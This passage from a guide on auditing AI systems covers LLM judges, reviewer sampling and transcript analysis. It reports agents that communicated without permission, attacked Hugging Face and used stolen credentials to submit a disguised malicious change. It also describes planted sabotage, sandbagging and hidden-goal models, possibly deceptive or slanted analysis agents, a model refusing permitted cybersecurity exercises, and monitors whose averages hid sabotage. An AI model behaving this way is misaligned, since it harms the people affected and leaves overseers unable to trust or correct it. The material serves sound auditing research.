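best share = √(0.616/0.384 × 0.02/5) = √0.0064 = 8%

To match the precision of 400 human labels, the judge should read about 3,230 conversations and people should review about 259 of them. The judge costs $65 and the reviewers cost $1,295, for a total of $1,360. This is about 32% less than the $2,000 cost of 400 human reviews without a judge. If the shop wants the judge to read all 10,000 conversations to find violations worth fixing, the judge costs $200 and people need to review about 250 conversations, for a total of $1,450.

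An auditor who gave each flag the weight of a whole violation would have to review about 34% of the conversations, and the best possible saving would be 1%.

At these prices, the quality of the judge has a much greater effect on the saving than its cost:

| *r*² | Best share to review | Saving compared with human labels alone |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.015 | 51% | none |
| 0.2 | 13% | 15% |
| 0.384 | 8% | 32% |
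| 0.8 | 3% | 75% |

The first row is for the judge for the million transcripts. Even a free judge can't save more than *r*², which is 38% for the shop. The shop's saving is 32%. Doubling the price of a judgement to 4 cents would lower that only to 29%, and raising the price of a review to $50 instead would increase it only to 36%.

A judge with an *r*² of 0.384 saves money only if a judgement costs less than about 12% of what a review costs. At 2 cents a judgement, a review would have to cost more than 17 cents. Choi and colleagues derive a similar condition for the rate correction, and the shop's judge would fail that condition even if it were free.

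Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a policy that makes an expensive review more likely where the cheap judge is less certain. They used it to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1, with a small model as the judge and Gemini 1.5 Flash in place of the human reviewer. To get a typical error of 5 points, the policy needed about 40% of the budget required when the expensive reviewer labelled everything. The researchers took the policy's settings from comparisons of other models. When they had to use 200 labels to find the settings, the gains were smaller.

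On two of the datasets, including one with real human labels, reviewing uncertain items more often was only slightly better than reviewing a fixed share at random. The small judge's stated uncertainty predicted its errors poorly. For a first audit, a fixed share seems better because it is simpler and most of the saving comes from using the judge at all.

The same formulas apply when the cheap reviewer is a person. An auditor could have crowdworkers label many outputs and experts label a few of them, then use the gap between the two to correct the crowdworkers' average. If a crowd label costs 50 cents, an expert label costs $50 and *r*² is again 0.384, experts should review about 13% of the items, which saves about 28%. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies here too. If the crowdworkers' majority label is right less often than the audited system, crowd labels can at best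 halve the number of expert labels needed.

### Reviewers' time and pay

*JudgeLM* (2023) describes a set of 100,000 GPT-4 judgements that cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each. The cost depends on how much text the judge reads and writes, so judging a long agent transcript can cost far more than judging a short reply.

The cost of a human review depends mostly on how long it takes, which varies widely. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, unaided crowdworkers spent 54 seconds on each conversation excerpt. At that speed, 400 reviews would take six hours, compared with 33 hours at five minutes each. In EuroExec, where two experts graded each answer, Arnal and colleagues needed more than 4,000 hours for about 5,000 grades, or roughly 50 minutes per grade. At that rate, 400 reviews would take more than 300 hours, and adding a second reviewer for every item would double the time.

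At $60 an hour, including recruitment and supervision, the illustrative $5 would buy five minutes of a reviewer's time. A 50-minute expert grade would cost $50 at that rate, and experts may charge considerably more. The auditor also has to pay for training, adjudication and the labeling of any items included only to test reviewers.

Payment per item can hide very low pay. At $1 per review, a reviewer earns about $67 an hour if each review takes 54 seconds, $12 if it takes five minutes and $1.20 if it takes 50 minutes. Paying per item also rewards reviewers for hurrying or for pasting the output into a chatbot. Either can introduce errors that the formulas above don't account for, because they assume human labels are correct. An auditor can avoid these problems by timing a pilot, paying by the hour and allowing enough time to read each item. Publishing the hourly pay and median time per review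 with the results would let readers judge how the auditor treated the reviewers and how carefully the reviewers could have worked.

Some costs arise only when an auditor repeats the work. Arnal and colleagues warn that as they lose access to the experts who graded the first models, extending EuroExec to newer ones becomes harder. New experts would grade somewhat differently, so their results would need statistical checks against the old ones. An auditor who expects to test later versions of a system should set aside money for new reviewers to regrade some of the old outputs, because otherwise a change of reviewers could look like a change in the system.

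## What happens when there is too much for people to read?

A support conversation takes a few minutes to read, so the electronics shop can estimate what its reviews will cost. AI agents can leave far longer records. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that test runs can use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task. At that length, auditors have AI models do most of the reading, so the auditors mainly see the parts those models report.

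### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks communicated with each other without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits in July and August, trying to establish what had happened. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation's methods and limitations in detail.

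The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts alone to about 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, one person reading full time would need 40 years to finish them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed sub-agents. This used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR took no payment for the investigation. For each of twelve types of behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript, listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Analysis agents then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote up what they found. The agents produced well over a thousand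 pages of analysis.

The investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with parts of transcripts, usually ones an analysis agent had picked out. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. But for three of the twelve searches, they didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis. According to Albergotti, Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it depended so heavily on AI.

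### Errors, charitable summaries and possible deception

METR acknowledges that the analysis agents made errors the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent missed a large amount of the data while preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain. Some results depended heavily on how the classifier interpreted its instructions. It flagged at least 20% of the agents for one type of behaviour, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%.

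GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first account may have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change.

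METR didn't see either analysis agent tell an outright lie, so someone who checked only the individual facts might have accepted both accounts. A consistent slant is worse for an audit than random mistakes, because reading more summaries that share it doesn't cancel it out. METR worries that this slant has made its own impressions of the incident too charitable, and that they may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

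The investigators also couldn't rule out that the analysis agents were deceiving them. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself been involved in the incident, where it made up about 5% of the agents. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have. An auditor could have another developer's model repeat part of the work, if the company under audit allows it. That would make a coordinated deception less likely, though two models can still make the same mistake.

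### Checks that people could still make

The investigators tried to spot-check the analysis, but a message or a line of an agent's reasoning often made little sense without a lot of context, so verifying one sentence could mean reading much of a transcript. The analysis agents' reports were also long and hard to follow, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR says the investigators had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent.

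One check that did work tested whether the evidence was complete. By their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They drew 100 random messages and had an analysis agent look for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analysis agent found the transcripts for only three of those. This suggested that the investigators had been studying a minority of the relevant activity.

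OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided a much more complete set, which led the investigators to expand and revise their report substantially. OpenAI also searched again for the writers of the original 15 messages and found six. The analysis agent had therefore missed half of the messages it could have traced, although its main conclusion was right.

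On the third visit, the investigators drew 100 new messages and told the analysis agent to try other methods whenever a search failed. It traced 93 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to an agent that was probably responsible. It could not trace the last one. If the tracing is correct, one failure in 100 gives 95% confidence that the transcripts include the agents that wrote at least about 95% of the messages. AI still did the searching, but each successful search ends at a specific line in a transcript, which a person can look up. A claim about an agent's motives is much harder to check this way.

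The investigators also checked the timeline against an outside record. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators and their analysis agents built a program to estimate them from moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example in a web server's response. They tested the program by hiding about 139,000 known times from it, one by one. Half of its estimates were within about 12 seconds of the hidden time, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test was too easy, because most of the known times had others close by.

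They then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and the program's estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. A sample of 20 could easily miss rare large errors, but OpenAI's answers came from records that the analysis agents had not helped produce.

METR defends its reliance on AI by saying that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without it. This is a good reason to use AI, but it doesn't make the findings more reliable, and METR doesn't suggest that it does. METR believes that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, and it is less confident in this investigation than in those of simpler incidents. The figures for completeness and timing are probably more reliable than the descriptions of what the agents were thinking.

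### Reading a few transcripts and counting the rest

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an easier version of this problem when it wanted to know whether models' pass rates on cybersecurity exercises were a fair measure of their ability. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* describes 6,390 attempts, ten by each of nine models at each of 71 tasks. Many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words.

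Researchers first read some of the failed attempts at ten tasks. They noticed that some models refused to do the work, while others gave up partway and began asking the user for help or telling the user what to do. The researchers then used software to measure how common these problems were.

The most important finding needed only very simple software. A message count showed that about 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually entered into the tool for submitting answers. A keyword search also found refusals in 30% of this model's transcripts. Its pass rate was a poor measure of its ability because it had left nearly a third of the exercises unattempted.

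The researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for statements with less predictable wording, such as a claim that the task was impossible. It was more reliable when given one message at a time than when given a whole transcript. Searching 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30, so searching all 6,390 would have cost about £2,100 at the same rate. The researchers only spot-checked GPT-4.1's verdicts and acknowledge that a statistical check would have been better.

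Unlike METR's investigators, these researchers could confirm their main result without trusting a model's interpretation, because refusals have standard wording. They also started by reading transcripts themselves, so they knew what to count. The message counts would probably have revealed this problem anyway, but a model that gives up in varied language would be harder to detect.

### Models with planted flaws

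Neither investigation could measure everything its automated readers had missed, because nobody had a complete list of what the transcripts contained. Auditing games avoid this problem. One team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The first team can score the audit because it knows the flaw.

Anthropic proposed this method in 2025 and gave teams of human researchers a model with a hidden goal to investigate. People can play a particular game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors to produce meaningful statistics. AI agents can start the same game afresh as many times as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such agents:

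- An investigator agent played the game that the human teams had been given. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, often because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.
- An evaluation agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had specified. In 88% of runs, its tests could tell models with the behaviour from models without it.
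- A third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many transcripts that a person had to review.

The 13% and 42% may be too high for a new game, because Anthropic also used this one while developing the agent.

Human experts can also misjudge models badly, even after weeks of auditing them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which three or four people had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accusing all three of the others. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they had two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average.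 The opposing team had designed the models to mislead them, and one game can't establish a general success rate.

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automates much of this kind of audit. According to Anthropic, Petri uses an agent to test a model in long conversations with simulated users and tools, then scores and summarises the model's behaviour. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make it harder for models to notice that they are being tested.

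In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how well Petri works with and without a person. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and included two models without this training. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly. Petri's overall report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

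Petri had noticed the sabotage by the other two. Its summaries and scores for individual transcripts were almost always right, but the evidence disappeared when it combined them. The overall report left out the incriminating cases, and the averages barely changed. To see why, suppose 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the other 1,980 average 2:

(20 × 10 + 1,980 × 2) / 2,000 = 2.08

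An auditor who looked only at the average score would have little reason to suspect this model. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts that scored highest, including those that scored highest for bizarre behaviour.

This was one game with one experienced auditor, and the saboteurs did not try to hide. The two other models also behaved more erratically than the models Anthropic releases. If they had behaved as well as those, the average scores would have identified all three saboteurs. The averages failed because the sabotage was hard to distinguish from a lot of other odd behaviour. The same problem could arise when an auditor examines a model early in its development.

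Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested agents without human help on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and not to admit it. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour in each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

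| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and the most effective extra tool | 58.0% |

The most effective tool had another model write a varied set of prompts, tried them all, and gave the agent every response. Petri's summaries lowered the overall success rate but helped with some behaviours. With them, the agent recognised models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but recognised a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60. Petri ran its standard scenarios, which weren't designed to cover all of these behaviours.

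Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or failed to work out what the evidence meant. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But even the 58% looks generous, because it allows ten guesses, and an auditor who receives ten suspicions still has to find out which one is true.

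### What auditors can delegate

Several tools now let auditors search transcripts. Inspect Scout, an open-source library, runs "scanners" that look for a chosen pattern in each transcript. Mohl and colleagues describe how another tool, Docent, helped researchers studying 21,730 agent runs discover that a bug had leaked test data to one agent. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool with two separate kinds of scanner. One kind extracts recorded facts, such as when a person stepped in, and the other uses a language model to classify what an agent was doing.

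An auditor can safely leave counting, keyword searches and the extraction of recorded facts to software, as long as somebody checks that the program works and the log is complete. A model can also find passages for a person to read, because the person will see whether each one is relevant. The auditor should be much more cautious about letting a model decide which findings matter, explain an agent's motives or draw the overall conclusion. METR's analysis agents, Petri and the AuditBench agent often went wrong on these tasks.

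When a model makes claims about a transcript, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends making it cite the relevant passages, which reduces false claims and helps people verify the rest. The paper also advises adding any change in what counts as a failure to the human annotators' rubric as well as the scanner's prompt, so that people and the scanner grade by the same standard.

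If a long AI-written report cites transcripts for its claims, an auditor can test it by checking a random sample of them. Suppose the auditor checks 60 claims and finds six that the transcripts don't support. The report's error rate is then about 10%, and probably between 4% and 21%. At 15 minutes per claim, this takes 15 hours, however long the report is. *Transect* points out that agreement on the model's category labels doesn't show that its written descriptions are accurate, so checking the labels can't replace checking the claims.

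People can't find what the report left out by checking a sample of its claims, so they also have to read some randomly chosen transcripts, just as they would sample the outputs that a judge didn't flag. Mohl and colleagues calculate how many transcripts without a violation are needed to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more. They use the same reasoning as for the 300 items without a failure, except that they assume people detect 80% of violations and scanners detect 50%.

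The first row below gives their results, and the others apply the same method to lower rates.

| Violation rate to rule out | Transcripts read by people | Transcripts read by a scanner |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 75 | 120 |
| 1% | 370 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 3,700 | 6,000 |

The scanner needs only 60% more transcripts than people do, and it is usually far cheaper. But this calculation depends on knowing how many violations the scanner detects, and Mohl and colleagues found that this varied widely between benchmarks, types of violation and models. They tested their scanners on flaws in benchmarks, such as broken tools or answers that an agent could look up. The scanners found confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that the human reviewers would have struggled to find unaided. However, the reviewers could see the scanners' output while they graded the test transcripts, so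 the results may overstate how well the scanners work.

If people can't reliably find violations by reading very long transcripts, an auditor can test the AI reader with planted ones. If the auditor adds a known violation to each of 20 transcripts and the AI reader finds 18, it probably catches between 68% and 99% of violations like these. Real ones may be subtler, so the auditor should include some that they expect the AI to miss. They should also check whether the planted violations appear in the final summary, because Petri recognised the sabotage in individual transcripts but left it out of its overall report.

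Whatever these tests show, a person should read the transcripts that the AI rates most alarming and base the conclusion on the transcripts themselves. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied 71 auditors and found that they often accepted an AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. As with individual labels, auditors can guard against this by recording their own conclusion before they see the AI's.

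## Do the measurements stay accurate while a deployed model changes?

In the examples so far, the electronics shop's assistant, judge and reviewers have mostly stayed the same. In practice, the shop may update the assistant or its warranty terms, customers may start asking about new products, and the judge's supplier may replace the underlying model. If the shop measures violations every month, it has to work out whether a change in the figure comes from the assistant or from something else.

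### What can move the score

Suppose the judge flagged 11.9% of conversations last month and flags 14.9% this month. Any of these changes could explain the rise:

| What changed | How it produces a flag rate of 14.9% |
|---|---|
| The assistant | It breaks policy in 12% of conversations instead of 8%. |
| Its users | Questions about damaged goods rise from 20% to 36% of conversations. The assistant still breaks policy in 28% of those and 3% of the rest. |
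| The rubric | A new rule makes another 4% of conversations count as violations. |
| The judge | A new version wrongly flags 9.2% of acceptable conversations instead of 6%. |

The assistant has become worse only in the first case. When the mix of questions changes, customers receive more false promises only because they ask more of the questions the assistant has always handled badly.

Reviewers' standards can drift too, which changes the labels the shop uses to correct its figures but not what the judge flags. If a stricter team takes over and labels an extra 4% of conversations as violations, the violation rate will seem to rise from 8% to 12%.

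Changes in the assistant and the judge can also cancel out, so a steady score is weak evidence that nothing has changed. If the assistant's true violation rate rises to 12% while a new judge wrongly flags only 2.6% of acceptable conversations, the flag rate will still be 11.9%.

### Regrading the same items

An auditor can test for changes in the judge by having it regularly regrade gold items, which have settled reference labels. The items and labels stay the same, so if the judge's scores shift by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

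In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) builds a monitor around this idea. One test checks the scores of new outputs for a fall in quality. Another tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on gold items. If only the test on new outputs raises an alarm, the monitor attributes the change to the assistant. If the gold-item test raises an alarm first, or soon after the other test, the monitor attributes the change to the judge.

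When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the assistant. Li also tried a stricter grading prompt, which also changed the scores of new outputs, and the monitor identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, a common alternative, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. For the same reason, an auditor can't rely on an ordinary 95% interval if they keep checking it and stop when it looks good.

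When both tests raise an alarm close together, the monitor attributes the alarms to the judge, even if the assistant has also become worse. Gold items can't show whether the judge scores new kinds of conversation accurately. If the shop starts selling drones and nobody gives the judge the drone warranty, its scores on the gold items, which are old conversations about phones, won't change. Only people who label recent conversations will notice the problem.

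Fixed items are also useful when a team changes its judges on purpose. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* describes a case at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, where only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct. The team softened some rubrics, chose a suitable model for each judge, and required several runs to agree before flagging anything. These changes raised the share of correct flags to 49%. To check that the judges hadn't become too lenient, the team tested them on a set of invented, egregious failures, and all 21 judges caught every one. The set doesn't test for subtler failures, so the judges may now miss some that they used to catch.

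### Replacing the judge model

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether newer judges are stricter. Old and new versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals with the same instructions.

| Replacement | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
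| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (possibly no change) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some proposals would move in or out of the top 30% even if the same version scored them twice, but the averages don't show how much the selection changes. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different, relevant justification for each, so someone reading only the justifications might not have noticed the identical scores. Rewording the prompt partly fixed this, and the same model could still distinguish good work from bad on code reviews.

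Zhang and Yang recommend different responses depending on what has changed:

- If all scores have moved by a similar amount and the order is the same, the auditor can convert old scores to the new scale.
- If the judge now ranks items differently, no conversion can restore the old order, so the auditor has to rescore the old items.
- If the judge gives nearly everything the same score, the auditor shouldn't use it.

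They estimate that about 200 judge calls on items of known quality are enough to distinguish these cases. They set the check's thresholds after seeing some of their results, which could make the check look better than it is, but it also gave the matching diagnosis on two later pairs of models. Auditors should include ordinary items in the check as well as obvious successes and failures, because the new Gemma judge was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the specially assembled test set but only 0.11 stricter on the wider pool.

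### How Meta maintains its judges and reviewers

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a process at Meta that checks the judges and reviewers together. It draws on two and a half years of data from AI agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. A statement such as "we ship to that address in three days" may be true for only some merchants, so all the judges get their facts from a single versioned store. Otherwise, two judges could grade the same conversation against different price lists.

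Meta records whether the agent completed the customer's tasks and, if it didn't, what went wrong. It separates model failures, where the agent could have answered correctly but didn't, from knowledge gaps, where the merchant had never supplied the necessary information. Meta needs to tell these apart because it can improve the model but can only ask the merchant for missing information, such as a price.

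Conversations sampled for review go through these steps:

1. The judge and a reviewer each label the conversation. The reviewer doesn't see the judge's label, which avoids the anchoring described earlier.
2. If the labels agree, Meta accepts them. If they don't, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and makes the decision.
3. Meta's best annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.
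4. Depending on what caused a disagreement, Meta corrects the label or the reviewer, clarifies the guidelines, or improves the judge.

Stronger reviewers see only the disputed conversations, so they have time for the hardest cases. But they don't see errors that the judge and the first reviewer share. An auditor who copies this process should include labels on which the judge and first reviewer agreed in the audited sample.

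Meta also mixes gold items into reviewers' normal work without telling them. Reviewers may take more care when they know they are being tested, so unannounced items better show how they normally work. Tests on gold items every two weeks led Meta to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. When quality fell on one product, an investigation helped raise the share of failed conversations that reviewers caught from 58% to 80%. On another product, the share of knowledge gaps caught rose from 24% to 81%. Luo and Gao present both increases as recoveries from incidents, so the increases don't show how much the process improves reviewers' work in general.

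An auditor needs a fair number of gold items to detect gradual drift. If a team's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the auditor needs about 200 gold items from before the change and 200 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. That is usually practical for a whole team, but not for each reviewer.

Meta keeps two kinds of gold set. It uses one to test reviewers and assign their work, and adds newly settled cases to it. It uses the other, a fixed set that experts have agreed on, to test new versions of the judge. The fixed set lets Meta compare versions, but it gradually becomes less like current conversations. The renewed set stays relevant, but a lower score on it may only mean the latest items are harder.

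### Net detection rate

Agreement between reviewers is a poor guide to whether a process like this is working, since it may fall as reviewers learn to spot failures that they used to miss. Meta instead tracks the net detection rate (NDR), which compares labels with an audited reference:

NDR = sensitivity − false-positive rate

An NDR of 1 means the labels are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than chance. Statisticians have used the same measure since 1950 under the name Youden's J. The shop's judge has an NDR of 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74, which is the number the auditor divided by to correct the judge's raw rate.

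The earlier formula for the raw rate can therefore be written as:

raw rate = false-positive rate + NDR × true rate

If the judge's error rates stay the same, subtracting one month's raw rate from another's removes the false-positive rate and leaves:

measured change = NDR × true change

When the assistant's violation rate rises by 4 percentage points, the shop's judge, with an NDR of 0.74, reports a rise of only about 3 points (0.74 × 4). With an NDR of 0.22, it would report a rise of less than 1 point. A low NDR can make a serious decline or a real improvement look like random variation.

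Under this formula, improving the judge also changes the flag rate, which makes old and new figures hard to compare. If the shop raises its judge's sensitivity to 95% and lowers its false-positive rate to 1%, the flag rate falls from 11.9% to 8.5%, although the assistant still breaks policy in 8% of conversations. Luo and Gao say that auditors should remeasure NDR after any change to the product, its traffic, the guidelines, the reference process, or the judge's prompt or model.

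A judge can have a high NDR even when most of its flags are wrong. The judge in the earlier example of a million transcripts has an NDR of 0.85, but fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. Meta therefore also tracks precision (the share of flags that are correct) and other measures.

### What happened at Meta

Meta's judges had been in production for more than a year before anyone measured their combined NDR against audited labels from live conversations. The individual judges' measurements had looked acceptable, but the combined NDR for model failures was slightly below zero.

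| Audit | NDR for model failures | NDR for knowledge gaps |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Fourth and final | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human-led process, final | 0.611 | 0.553 |

The share of conversations that the judges labelled as model failures gave almost no information about how common model failures were (−0.022). Errors can add up when a system combines several judges. Meta's system reports a model failure if any one of its judges finds a fault. If six judges each wrongly flag 5% of good conversations, and their errors are independent, about 26% of good conversations will be flagged by at least one judge. An auditor should therefore check the final figure against human labels, even if each judge does well in its own tests.

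By the final audit, the judges had a higher NDR than the human-led process on knowledge gaps but a lower one on model failures. Luo and Gao suggest that software may be well suited to checking a merchant's records systematically. Without confidence intervals, it is hard to know how much of either difference is due to chance.

They also compared three ways of deciding whether an agent had completed the customer's task: the judge alone, people alone, and both together. The NDR rows in this table follow from the precision, recall and accuracy they report.

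| | Judge alone | People alone | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First agent: accuracy | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| First agent: NDR | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Second agent: accuracy | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Second agent: NDR | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Combined review did best for both agents. For the first agent, people's accuracy was barely above the 67% they would have reached by labelling every task incomplete. For the second, the judge and the people were equally accurate, but the judge was much better at telling completed tasks from incomplete ones.

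The advantage of combined review is less certain than it looks. The first agent's percentages match a sample of 78 conversations. If that was the sample size, combined review was correct on 64 and the judge on 59, a difference of only five. Meta's workflow also uses a stronger reviewer to settle disputes, and the comparison doesn't show whether two people with the same stronger reviewer would have done as well.

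The improvement over time has several possible causes too. Over four and a half months of continuous measurement for one agent in one locale, the judge's NDR rose by 0.17 to 0.55 on four measures, while the reviewers' rose by 0.11 to 0.16. In that time, Meta revised its guidelines, released new judges, trained reviewers and changed the audit sample. Luo and Gao acknowledge that their observational data can't separate the effects of these changes.

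Over the next ten weeks, nearly every measure stayed flat, and the judge's NDR for knowledge gaps fell by 0.07, about two-fifths of its earlier gain. After that, the reviewers' labels matched the audit reference on every measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from that point as unmeasurable, not perfect. They don't give a cause, but the reference may have stopped being independent, as it would if auditors had started confirming whatever the reviewers chose. If disagreement disappears, auditors should have someone label a new sample without seeing the earlier labels.

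### Netflix's weekly sample

Netflix monitors a simpler task, in which a model writes short explanations for the company's recommendations, such as why someone who liked one romantic comedy might enjoy another. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Netflix generated hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week. An LLM judge checks each one before members can see it. If an explanation fails, the model can revise it up to three times, and Netflix drops it if it still fails.

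Each week during the tests, people regraded about 300 explanations. At least three people graded each one, and Netflix treated the majority label as correct. The sample included explanations that passed immediately, passed after revision, or never passed. Without the last group, Netflix couldn't have estimated how many good explanations the judge had rejected. The sample also favoured newly added titles, where problems were most likely to appear.

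Netflix measures how well the judge and each rater match the majority, and raises an alert if:

judge's score < raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The limit loosens in weeks when people also find the explanations difficult, but it also loosens if the raters get worse. Suppose three raters catch 90%, 85% and 80% of the bad explanations. Their average is 85% and the standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge has to catch at least 75%, which is two standard deviations below the average. If they catch 95%, 80% and 65% instead, the judge only has to catch 50%. An auditor who uses this rule should add a fixed minimum and test the raters separately with gold items.

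After an alert, Netflix automatically revises the judge's rubric, but a person has to approve the new version, and the company keeps the old one in case it needs to revert. The judge stayed within the limit every week of a five-week test, so none of this happened. That may mean the judge was stable, but small changes are hard to detect in samples of this size. If 30 of the 300 explanations were bad and the judge caught 27, its true sensitivity could be from about 74% to 97%. Kong and colleagues also note that experiments lasting months can't show how well the process would work as conditions change over several years.

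Reviewers who read the sample noticed problems that the alert couldn't detect, such as explanations that met every required criterion but were still confusing, and comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Netflix's October blog post about the process adds that an explanation could satisfy a criterion with a single vague adjective such as "moving", according to a Japanese summary, FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026). When such problems recur, experts revise the guidelines, which serve as both the raters' instructions and the starting point for the judges' rubrics. This keeps people and software on the same standard, but earlier results were based on the old one.

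### Google's three checks

Google also published guidance on auditing LLM judges in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that the guidance recommends checking whether a judge gives the same output the same score each time, how well it agrees with human experts after correcting for chance, and whether several judges agree with each other.

These checks are useful together, but each can mislead on its own. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score, as the new version of Mistral does, can look very consistent. Comparing its scores with people's would reveal the problem.

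Agreement corrected for chance tests a judge well at one point in time, but it is harder to interpret as a trend. At a violation rate of 8%, the shop's judge has a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. If the shop fixes most of the assistant's faults and the rate falls to 2%, kappa falls to 0.32, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed and its NDR is still 0.74. An auditor who tracked only kappa might replace a judge that was working as well as before.

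Google suggests that comparing different models can reveal a decline in a judge's quality without immediate human review. This can work when one model changes and the others don't, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another. Together, they provided only about as much information as two independent judges. If several judges start to disagree, auditors have good reason to investigate, but they still need human labels when the judges continue to agree.

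### What to record and recheck

For each result, an auditor should save the conversations, the judge's outputs and the human labels, and record which version of everything produced them. The necessary checks depend on what changes:

| What changed | What to record | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's model, prompt or tools | Exact version and date of change | The judge's error rates, using people's labels on a new random sample |
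| The users or their questions | Share of conversations by topic and language | Error rates in the groups that have grown |
| Business facts, such as warranty terms | Which facts applied to each conversation | Gold items whose correct label depends on those facts |
| The rubric, or the rules for combining judges | Full text of the old and new versions | A sample of old conversations, graded under both versions |
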